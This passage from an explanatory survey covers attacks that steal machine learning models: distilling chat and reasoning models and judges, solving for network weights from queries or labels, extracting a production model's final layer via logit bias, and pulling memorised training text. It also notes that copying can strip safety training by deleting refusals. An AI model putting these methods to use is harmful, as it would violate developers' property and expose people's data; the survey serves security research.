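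Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Model Leeching*, extended the attack to a commercial chat model, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. They sent it about 100,000 questions from SQuAD, the public dataset behind the passage task above, and asked for the exact answer from each passage. After removing errors and unusable replies, they had 83,335 examples, which took 48 hours and cost 50 dollars to collect. They used 76,130 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa-Large, a public model similar to BERT, and kept the rest for testing. The copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. Its answers matched SQuAD's own 75% of the time, compared with 74% for ChatGPT.

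Birch and colleagues also trained the same base models on SQuAD's own answers, and these models did about as well at the task as the copies. An attacker who wanted only accuracy on SQuAD would have gained almost nothing from querying ChatGPT, because the correct answers were already free to download. The attack would save money on tasks where no such answers exist. Birch and colleagues estimate that a commercial labelling service would have charged 3,600 dollars for the whole set. Training on ChatGPT's answers did make the copies more similar to ChatGPT, by up to 10.49% on exact matches, which helps an attacker prepare another attack. They inserted misleading sentences into passages, kept those that fooled the copy, and sent them to ChatGPT. They report an 11% increase over a starting success rate of 26%.

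Zhao and colleagues write that research has shown it is possible to replicate "GPT-3.5-like performance with minimal resources". Model Leeching supports this only for the task of picking an answer out of a passage. The copied model cannot hold a conversation or write a program.

### Style without knowledge

By the spring of 2023, several groups had tried to imitate ChatGPT broadly by fine-tuning open models on its responses, and some reported near parity. Vicuna's developers rated their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested these claims using GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, as base models. They built the broad training set without querying ChatGPT, because users had already posted enough of its output online. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website, 27,000 responses from a public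 research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers.

The copies looked good at first. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the copy's responses as at least as good as ChatGPT's. The copies also picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. GPT-4, acting as a judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of LLaMA's responses and 98% of the copy's.

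Accuracy did not follow. On tests of general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, however much of the broad data they had trained on. In one example, the copy answered a technical question about machine learning in ChatGPT's format, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, and got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors. The results on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, show what happened with broad and narrow training data:

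| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no imitation | 17 |
| LLaMA 7B, broad imitation | 10 |
| LLaMA 7B, narrow imitation | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B, no imitation | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B, broad imitation | 15 |
| LLaMA 13B, narrow imitation | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

Narrow imitation on the 6,000 generated trivia questions closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. Those question-answer pairs are unlikely to have contained the answers to most of the test questions. More probably, they taught LLaMA to state briefly and directly facts it had already learned in pre-training. This fits the explanation Gudibande and colleagues favour, that a model acquires its knowledge during pre-training and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to express that knowledge. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data, too little to add much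 knowledge. They also warn that training a model to give answers it has no basis for may teach it to guess.

If this is right, broad imitation fails when the target knows much more than the attacker's base model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would take a better base model or an enormous and more varied set of responses. They doubted that collecting such a set was feasible or worthwhile, though AI companies reported much larger collection campaigns in 2026. Gudibande and colleagues also expected companies that fine-tune a publicly available model on private data to be easier to imitate than companies with their own superior base model.

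### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Two openly published distillations from 2025, both trained on reasoning traces, produced large gains in accuracy, which the 2023 experiments had failed to do. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 7 processor-hours, which would cost about 21 dollars at an assumed rental price of 3 dollars per processor-hour.

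Before fine-tuning, the model solved 26.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Afterwards it solved 50.0%, and 56.7% when the researchers also made it continue reasoning at points where it would have stopped. With fine-tuning and the same technique, its score on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, rose from 49.0% to 59.6%. Both tests are scored on correct answers, so a confident tone cannot account for the improvement. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

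The figure of 1,000 examples understates the number of queries. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer about 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave an AIME score of only 36.7%, compared with 53.3% for all 59,000. Careful selection shortened training but didn't reduce the number of queries, because the researchers made it after collecting all the responses. An attacker who could recognise good questions in advance would avoid most of those queries.

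In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) used its own reasoning model, R1, to help produce about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of which involved reasoning. It then fine-tuned several open models on all of them. The table shows three of the results.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Copy based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Copy based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
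| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples. After more than 10,000 steps, the model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, far fewer than the copy that had learned from R1. For a model of this size, imitating a stronger model worked better than learning by trial and error.

These results contradict the 2023 paper's title more than its argument. They show that imitation can transfer a method of working and greatly raise the share of correct answers. But the same 800,000 examples produced scores from 28.9% to 72.6% depending on the base model, a dependence that Gudibande and colleagues described. The Qwen models had also seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so training on a thousand traces could draw on knowledge they already had. The results do not show that a small set of responses can teach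 a model facts it has never encountered. Both papers measure accuracy and not fidelity, so they do not establish whether the copies fail on the same problems as their targets.

### Copying a judge

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, both for testing and to provide the reward in training. A copied judge would let an attacker grade any number of answers without paying for further queries. Sun and colleagues tried to copy the grading ability of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two large open models and a dedicated reward model. The general-purpose models judged in three formats: scoring one answer from 1 to 10, choosing the better of two answers, and ranking three.

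Sun and colleagues found that capable judges are fairly consistent across the formats. Preferences inferred from a judge's separate scores matched the preferences it gave directly 88.7% of the time on average. Their method, JudgeStealer, therefore asks the target only for scores and derives the preferences and rankings from them. If three answers to one question receive 8, 6 and 6, the attacker can infer that the first beats each of the others, that those two tie, and how all three rank. Three queries thus yield seven training examples: three scores, three pairwise comparisons and one ranking.

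The method also tries to choose the questions that will improve the copy most. It favours those that differ from earlier questions, those where the copy's score is uncertain, and those where the copy's judgement changes when someone pads an answer with empty phrases or swaps the order of two answers. Training gives some credit for near misses, since a score of 7 is closer to the target's 8 than a score of 2 is. A final round of training mixes all three formats, because training on one after another partly erases what the copy learned from the earlier ones. Without that round, exact agreement on scores fell from 38.3% to 27.3%.

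The next table shows how often two copies of GPT-5.4 agreed with it on questions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Both copies are based on open Qwen3 models. Sun and colleagues gave the smaller one a budget of 600 queries.

| Copy and method | Same score | Within one point | Same preference | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, random queries in all formats | 25.0% | 48.7% | 56.3% | 63.0% |
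| 1.7 billion parameters, JudgeStealer | 38.3% | 59.1% | 77.1% | 63.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, JudgeStealer | 49.8% | 72.8% | 90.4% | 77.7% |

The copies reproduce preferences much better than scores. The abstract of *JUDGESTEALER* gives a best figure of 73.3% for scoring, but this counts scores within one point as agreement and comes from a different target, DeepSeek V4 Pro, for which exact agreement was 54.0%. Weak agreement on scores may not matter to an attacker who wants a reward signal, because training a model to write better answers depends mainly on knowing which of two answers is better. However, Sun and colleagues measured only how well the copies agree with the judge, not how much a model would improve if trained with a copied judge.

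An attacker who wants only the preferences might do better to spend every query on comparisons. When Sun and colleagues did this with all 600 queries, the small copy's agreement on preferences rose to 83.2% on Alpaca. On a second set of questions, however, JudgeStealer reached 78.3% and the comparison-only attack 75.3%. The outcome again depended heavily on the attacker's base model, with a large gain from the 1.7-billion to the 32-billion-parameter model.

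Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to explain each score before giving it, and trained on the explanations. With this training, the small JudgeStealer copy agreed with the target on 87.7% of preferences and 70.9% of rankings, but exact agreement on scores fell to 37.0%. The copy trained on random queries improved even more on preferences, from 56.3% to 85.2%, which removed much of JudgeStealer's advantage there. These gains can't all be credited to the target's reasoning, because an open model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the explanations for the comparisons and rankings that JudgeStealer derived from scores.

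A complete run for the small copy took 65 minutes and 34 seconds on a machine with Nvidia H200 processors. Sun and colleagues had collected the target's judgements beforehand and loaded them from storage, so this time probably leaves out the wait for a real service to respond. They give no price for the queries. The attacker also needs to start with a large pool of questions with three answers each, which Sun and colleagues generated with 25 language models. The attack used six hundred queries, far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands in the BERT attacks, but the BERT attackers could make up their inputs from Wikipedia at almost no cost.

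### Whether safety training carries over

Developers train chat models to avoid abusive language and to refuse some requests. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies learned part of this behaviour. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the copies' responses were less toxic than LLaMA's, and more imitation data reduced the toxicity further, because the copies learned to decline as ChatGPT did. This agrees with the rest of their results, since declining politely is closer to style than to knowledge. An attacker who copies ordinary conversations will therefore probably copy some refusals too.

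Distillation for reasoning can have the opposite effect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different base models and training data. LLaMA had received no safety training, so imitating ChatGPT could only add safe behaviour, whereas a base model that already refuses harmful requests can lose some of that behaviour in fine-tuning. A set of mathematics problems contains few requests that a model should refuse, so the copy sees few examples of refusal. An attacker can also delete every refusal from the collected responses before training.

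## Recovering the parameters exactly

Training a copy produces a model that resembles the target. An attacker can also treat the target's answers as equations and solve for the parameters. For the simplest models, this takes only a few queries.

### Solving for a logistic regression

A logistic regression has no hidden layers. It multiplies each of its $d$ input features by a weight, adds a bias and turns the sum into a probability:

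$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

The attacker can undo the last step by taking the log-odds of the returned probability, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$. Each query then gives one linear equation, and there are $d+1$ unknowns ($d$ weights and the bias), so $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough. Suppose a model has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5:

| Input | Returned probability | Log-odds | Conclusion |
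|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | the bias is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

Three queries give the attacker the whole model, including its outputs for inputs nobody has sent. The Amazon models that Tramèr and colleagues copied were of this kind.

The method depends on precise outputs. If the service rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the same three queries would give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. If it returned only a label, each query would show only whether the log-odds were positive.

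### Finding the point where a neuron switches on

A ReLU network with hidden layers is not linear, but it behaves as a linear function as long as no neuron switches between passing on its weighted sum and outputting zero. The attacker therefore looks for the inputs where a neuron switches, which *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* calls critical points. They appear as kinks on a graph of the network's output.

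An attacker can use five queries to find where the hidden neuron switches on in the one-input network $f(x) = 3\max(0,\,2x-4)+1$. Queries at 0 and 1 both return 1, so the graph is flat there. Queries at 3 and 4 return 7 and 13, which lie on the line $6x-11$. The two lines meet at $x=2$, and a fifth query there returns 1, as both lines predict. In a larger network, if several neurons switched between 1 and 3, the prediction would normally fail, and the attacker would split the interval and try again.

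The attacker now knows that the kink is at 2 and that the slope changes there by 6. This determines the function completely, but it doesn't reveal the 3 and the 2 separately, because $6\max(0,\,x-2)+1$ and $\max(0,\,6x-12)+1$ have the same graph. This scaling symmetry lets the attacker choose a convenient scale for each neuron.

With several inputs, the attacker measures the change of slope at a critical point $x^*$ in different directions. For a small step $\epsilon$ in direction $\Delta$,

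$$\frac{f(x^*+\epsilon\Delta)+f(x^*-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(x^*)}{\epsilon} = c\,|w\cdot\Delta|,$$

where $w$ holds the neuron's input weights and $c$ is the effect of the neuron's output on the final result. In the example above, a step of 0.1 gives $(1.6+1-2)/0.1 = 6$.

Suppose that another neuron has input weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and that $c=3$. Moving one input at a time gives slope changes of 6, 3 and 1.5, so the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. To compare their signs, the attacker moves two inputs together. Moving the first and second changes the slope by 3 instead of 6 + 3 = 9, so their effects partly cancel and the two weights have opposite signs. Moving the first and third changes it by 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, so those two weights have the same sign. The location of the kink then gives the bias.

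The attacker still has to determine whether the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) or (−2, 1, −0.5). Both put the kink in the same place, but they switch the neuron on at opposite sides of it. In the one-neuron example, the graph is flat on the side where the neuron is off, which identifies the sign. In a larger network, other neurons contribute a slope on both sides. If the layer has no more neurons than inputs, the attacker can usually find one change to the input that raises this neuron's sum by 1 and another that lowers it by 1, with every other neuron's sum unchanged. The attacker can then work out the sign by trying both changes from the kink, because the one towards the "off" side leaves the network's output unchanged.

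### Peeling off the layers

Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can compute its output for any input. The remaining layers form a smaller network whose inputs the attacker knows, so they can repeat the procedure on the next layer.

The attacker cannot tell in advance which layer a kink comes from, so they run the first-layer calculation on all of the kinks and keep the weight vectors that turn up more than once. Two kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, but kinks from deeper neurons give inconsistent ones because the result depends on which first-layer neurons were on.

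In deeper layers the attacker no longer controls a neuron's inputs directly. A ReLU outputs zero in place of any negative number, so about half of a layer's neurons output zero for any given input to the network. A weight that multiplies a zero has no effect on the output, so one kink reveals only some of a neuron's weights. The attacker has to find several kinks of the same neuron and combine the partial results, using the weights that appear in more than one result to put them all on the same scale.

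Rounding errors also build up from layer to layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* reports that an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable. To correct this, the attack used the partly finished copy to predict where further kinks should be, located the real ones nearby and solved for the weights again. This typically reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$.

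The signs were the hardest part to recover. When a layer has more neurons than inputs, the attacker cannot change one neuron's value while keeping the others fixed, so the 2020 attack tried every combination of signs. Each neuron added to the layer doubled the computation, though the number of queries stayed manageable. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but 256 neurons have $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$.

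### Progress since 2020

The largest network in the 2020 experiments had about 100,000 parameters and recognised handwritten digits from MNIST. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* reports extracting it in under an hour with $2^{21.5}$ (about 3 million) queries, or about 30 per parameter. On every input in the range tested, the copy's output was within about $2^{-25}$ ($3 \times 10^{-8}$) of the target's. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues had used fewer than half as many queries on a network of this size, but its copy's output could differ from the target's by as much as 34.

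This network had only one hidden layer, so the sign problem barely arose. Deeper targets were far smaller and took more queries per parameter. A network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 90 queries per parameter, and one with three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters took about 200.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the exhaustive search. Their main technique, the neuron wiggle, makes a small change to the input that affects the chosen neuron's sum much more than the others'. The neuron blocks the change if it is off and passes it through if it is on, which usually moves the output. The attacker compares opposite wiggles around a critical point. Other neurons sometimes obscure the effect, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 points and goes by the overall pattern.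 The work grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the number of neurons, instead of doubling with each added neuron.

The sign-recovery experiment used a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. It found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, but it did not recover the whole network. The complete attack combines this sign recovery with the 2020 method for finding the weights, and the claim that it runs in polynomial time rests on analysis as well as on this experiment.

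*Beyond Slow Signs in High-Fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) made sign recovery up to 14.8 times faster and found that recovering the weights then took longer than recovering the signs. They extracted a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 minutes using earlier methods. The 2020 attack took less time on a network six times larger with one hidden layer, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

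All these attackers knew the architecture in advance. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by guessing the width of each layer, counting up from 1. They can detect a wrong guess. If it is three neurons too high, for example, every weight vector recovered for the next layer ends in exactly three zeros, because the three extra neurons do not exist. The sign test also checks the guess, because a push towards the "off" side leaves the output unchanged only when the guessed width is right.

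With this second check, Shen and colleagues extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons in 44 minutes, using about 8.4 million queries, compared with two and a half hours and 13.6 million queries for the first check. In some tests on smaller networks, the researchers supplied the correct signs themselves, so not every result is a complete extraction. Even so, keeping the architecture secret seems to give a small ReLU network little protection. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks, a common design for images.

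Researchers have also studied extraction for activation functions other than the plain ReLU. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers PReLU, a variant that lets negative sums through with a reduced slope learned in training. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, extended extraction to four more functions, including ELU, which curves on its negative side. The 2020 paper predicted that any function not made of straight pieces would prevent its attack, so this restriction is looser than it first appeared.

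### When the service returns only labels

All of these measurements depend on slopes, which a service hides when it returns only a label. According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), the earlier papers treated label-only output as a defence against exact extraction. That paper presented the first attack in this setting, but the attack took exponential time and worked only on limited kinds of network. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) then gave a method for deep ReLU networks in general.

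The method uses the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the label changes. Between kinks the network is linear, so the boundary is flat there, and it bends wherever a neuron switches. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, describe the steps:

1. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until they pin down a point on the boundary.
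2. From there the attacker moves along the boundary in a straight line. When the line leaves the boundary, the boundary has bent, and a neuron has switched.
3. The attacker measures the tilt of the boundary on both sides of the bend. The two flat pieces meet along an edge, and every point of that edge lies on the surface where the neuron switches.
4. Two or more edges belonging to the same neuron fix the tilt of that surface, which gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign.

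Every step takes far more queries when the model returns only labels than when it returns numerical outputs. A label only shows which side of the boundary an input is on, so the attacker has to locate the boundary by binary search, which takes about 40 queries to fix a position to 40 binary digits. Measuring the boundary's tilt at one point requires a separate search for every input feature, or 784 searches for an MNIST image.

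The 2024 paper claimed polynomial complexity, but it assumed that the attacker could find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Ito and colleagues tested this assumption on networks of 20 layers with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that stayed in one state, on or off, for the largest share of random inputs. The probability of finding this neuron in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

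The chance of finding a neuron's bends was roughly proportional to its switching probability, which is the probability that exactly one of two random inputs turns it on. This equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of inputs that turn the neuron on. For a neuron that is off for one input in a billion, the switching probability is about one in 500 million.

The attacker can omit a neuron that is always off from the copy, because it contributes nothing. A neuron that is always on contributes to every answer, so omitting it distorts the weights that the attacker calculates for the next layer. Ito and colleagues reported at the cryptography conference CRYPTO 2026 that collecting more bends reduced this error only up to a point, so by their analysis label-only extraction does not always run in polynomial time.

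They also offered a way round the problem. A neuron that never switches off acts as a linear function, so its effect merges with the weights of the following layer, and the attacker can work out the combination from bends in that layer. The copy matches the target as long as the neuron stays on, which it does for almost every input, so the result falls slightly short of functional equivalence.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues had already predicted that neurons that are always on would merge into the next layer, but they reported finding none after training. The two reports probably differ because the networks differed in depth, with eight hidden layers in one and 20 layers in the other.

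In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported what they say was the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They note that an updated version of the 2024 paper also includes a full demonstration, but on an artificially constructed network whose weights were not learned from data.

Their main advance was again in recovering signs. The older method walked along the boundary in both directions from a bend and measured how soon another neuron switched, which took many more queries. The new method compares the neuron's weights with the tilts the attacker has already measured, and usually needs no queries. In a test on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 bends per neuron, it got 506 of 510 signs right. The older method got 337 right, and guessing would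 have got about 255. Both methods were given error-free measurements in this test, which a real attacker would not have.

The complete attacks were on much narrower networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The next table compares the two MNIST networks with the largest network from 2020 and the one that Shen and colleagues extracted without knowing its architecture. The last column gives the number of queries per weight.

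| Service returns | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 |
| Exact numbers, architecture unknown | 2 of 64 neurons | 54,912 | 8.4 million | 153 |
| Labels | 4 of 16 neurons | 13,472 | 5.3 billion | 395,000 |
| Labels | 6 of 16 neurons | 13,984 | 106 billion | 7.6 million |

Adding two layers of 16 neurons raised the number of queries twentyfold. Finding and measuring bends took nearly all the queries, about 264,000 per bend for the six-layer network. Google's lowest price in 2016 was 50 cents per 1,000 queries. At that price, the attack on the four-layer network would have cost about 2.7 million dollars, and the 2020 attack about 1,500 dollars.

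For every network tested, the copy gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, which is more impressive than the same agreement on images would be. The copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained agreed with the target on only 60.2% of random noise. The two studies used different networks and noise, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they fit the expectation that recovering the parameters reproduces a target's behaviour even on inputs far from ordinary data.

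### What still stands in the way

The label-only results show that exact extraction is possible without numerical outputs, though it takes enormous effort. The attacker must still be able to send arbitrary numbers as inputs, and the target must compute with high precision, usually 64-bit arithmetic. A service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 values per colour channel of a pixel, which rules out the tiny steps that the attacks use to measure slopes and tilts.

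Size is a more serious obstacle. The networks in the table have at most about 100,000 weights, while the image classifier trained on Instagram photographs had 193 million parameters and current language models have billions. None of the complete extractions described above involved attention layers, which language models use to relate words to one another.

There are also networks that no attacker could extract efficiently. Three ReLU neurons can produce a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike:

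$$f(x) = \max(0,\,x-a) - 2\max(0,\,x-a-\delta) + \max(0,\,x-a-2\delta).$$

Every query outside the interval from $a$ to $a+2\delta$ returns zero, which gives no indication of where the spike is. A slightly larger network can have a spike that appears only when ten inputs all fall within such narrow intervals. If each interval covers a thousandth of an input's range, there are $10^{30}$ places where the spike could be. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, for some networks, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's size.

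Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, although neurons that almost never switch cause a milder form of the same difficulty. Worst-case results can also make extraction look harder than it is. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Blum and Rivest that deciding whether a network of three neurons fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. The proof assumes a fixed list, so that barrier doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose the inputs and look for kinks.

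### The last layer of commercial language models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the models' interface for less than 20 dollars. Researchers have not recovered all the parameters of a large commercial model this way.

This was possible because the last step of a language model is linear, like the logistic regression. The earlier layers reduce the prompt to a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights $W$ to give one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while $h$ is typically a few thousand, so the logits cannot vary freely.

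Consider a model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, $s$ and $t$, whose logits are $s$, $t$, $s+t$ and $2s-t$. Three prompts might give these results:

| Hidden state (not visible to the attacker) | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
| (3, 2) | 3, 2, 5, 4 |

The third row of logits is three times the first plus twice the second. Every new row will be a combination of the first two, however many prompts the attacker sends. The rank, or number of independent rows, is therefore 2, which is the length of the hidden state. With a real model, the attacker collects logits for more prompts than the largest plausible $h$ and computes the rank. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found hidden states of 1,024 numbers for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, sizes that OpenAI had not disclosed.

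The same rows also give the weights, up to a symmetry. For any invertible table of numbers $G$,

$$W s = (W G)(G^{-1} s),$$

where $s$ now stands for the whole hidden state. A model with the last layer $WG$ and correspondingly adjusted hidden states would give identical answers, so the logits cannot show which version the developer uses. This is a broader form of the scaling symmetry in ReLU networks.

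The interfaces returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they let customers add a bias to any token's logit. An attacker could add a large bias to an unlikely token to push it into the returned list, then subtract the bias from its log-probability and compare the result with a reference token in the same response. Repeating this for other tokens revealed the complete list of logits.

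Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also determined the length of the hidden state in GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars. The last layer is a small part of such a model. An attacker who extracts it has some exact parameters but can't run the model, because all the layers that produce the hidden state are missing. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder.

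## Recovering the training data

Even an attacker with all of a language model's weights would have to recover the training text separately, and could recover only what the model has memorised. A chat service can also leak documents that it looks up in a database, separate from the weights, and adds to the prompt. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that extract these documents.

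### What models memorise

Researchers usually test for memorisation by cutting a passage of training text in two. They give the model the first part, the prefix, and check whether it continues with the second part, the suffix. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prefix can lead to different continuations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate how likely the exact suffix is. For a passage $z$ with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $j$ tokens, the probability is

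$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

A product of this many factors is tiny unless the model gives every token a probability close to 1. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token suffix has a probability of about 0.5%, and a 100-token suffix 0.0027%. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token suffix as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 87% per token. One quotation from *The Great Gatsby* reached 35.2% in a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, so prompting that model with the prefix would produce the exact suffix about once in three attempts.

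Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation increases with model size, prefix length, and the number of times a passage occurs in the training data. Experiments by Cooper and colleagues, who tested several models on Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, illustrate all three effects.

- Repetition: Phi 4, a model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only four short stretches. These were widely quoted texts, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably seen many times elsewhere. Developers often remove duplicates before training for this reason.
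- Model size: Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had memorised most of the book, and the version with 8 billion parameters far less.
- Prefix length: lengthening the prefix from 25 to 800 tokens made more passages extractable, but with diminishing gains, and some parts of the book remained out of reach at every length.

A longer prefix has a price for an attacker, who must already hold that much of the text.

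These tendencies do not predict what a model has memorised of a particular work. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of 10 characters and calculated $p_z$ for each passage. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 passages. The table shows how much of two books lay within suffixes with a probability of at least 1% or at least 50%.

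| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The two Llama models are almost equally large, so size can't explain the gap between them. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the smallest model had the highest share at the 50% threshold. These differences don't show up in averages. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

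### Generating, choosing and checking

The test above assumes that someone already has the text. An attacker without the text generates many outputs, picks those most likely to be training examples, and tries to verify them. Wang and Luan point out that this reduces extraction to membership inference, because the model generates the candidates and the attacker only has to decide which were in the training set.

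A large difference between the probabilities that two models give a text is a better guide for choosing candidates than a high probability alone, since any competent model gives a high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 written in order. A text with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store with a compression program that uses the model's predictions. Suppose the counting sequence takes 15 bits with the target and 18 with a smaller model, while a paragraph of legal text takes 20 bits with the target and 200 with the smaller model. The legal text is the better candidate, because general knowledge of language does not explain why the target predicts it so well.

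Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) used comparisons like this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the paper that established the attack. They generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with public weights, and selected 1,800. They identified 604 of these, about a third, as memorised training examples, some of which contained people's names and contact details. OpenAI had the training set and could confirm the matches, but an attacker would not have this help.

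In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023; peer-reviewed version 2025) applied the attack to ChatGPT. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct training examples for about 200 dollars in query fees, or roughly 2 cents each. The longest was just over 4,000 characters. They could not choose which examples they recovered. Because they had no access to the training set, they compared the outputs with a large collection of web text that probably overlapped with it, and accepted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

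### Why verification is hard

An output is extracted training data only if the text was in the training set, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. A model can also produce text it hasn't memorised. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly adds two numbers without having seen that sum. They also trained models on web text with every duplicate removed. When the training set was small, the models could complete all of its passages from a 32-token prefix. As the set grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate for passages the models had never seen, which meant that the apparent extractions were now good predictions.

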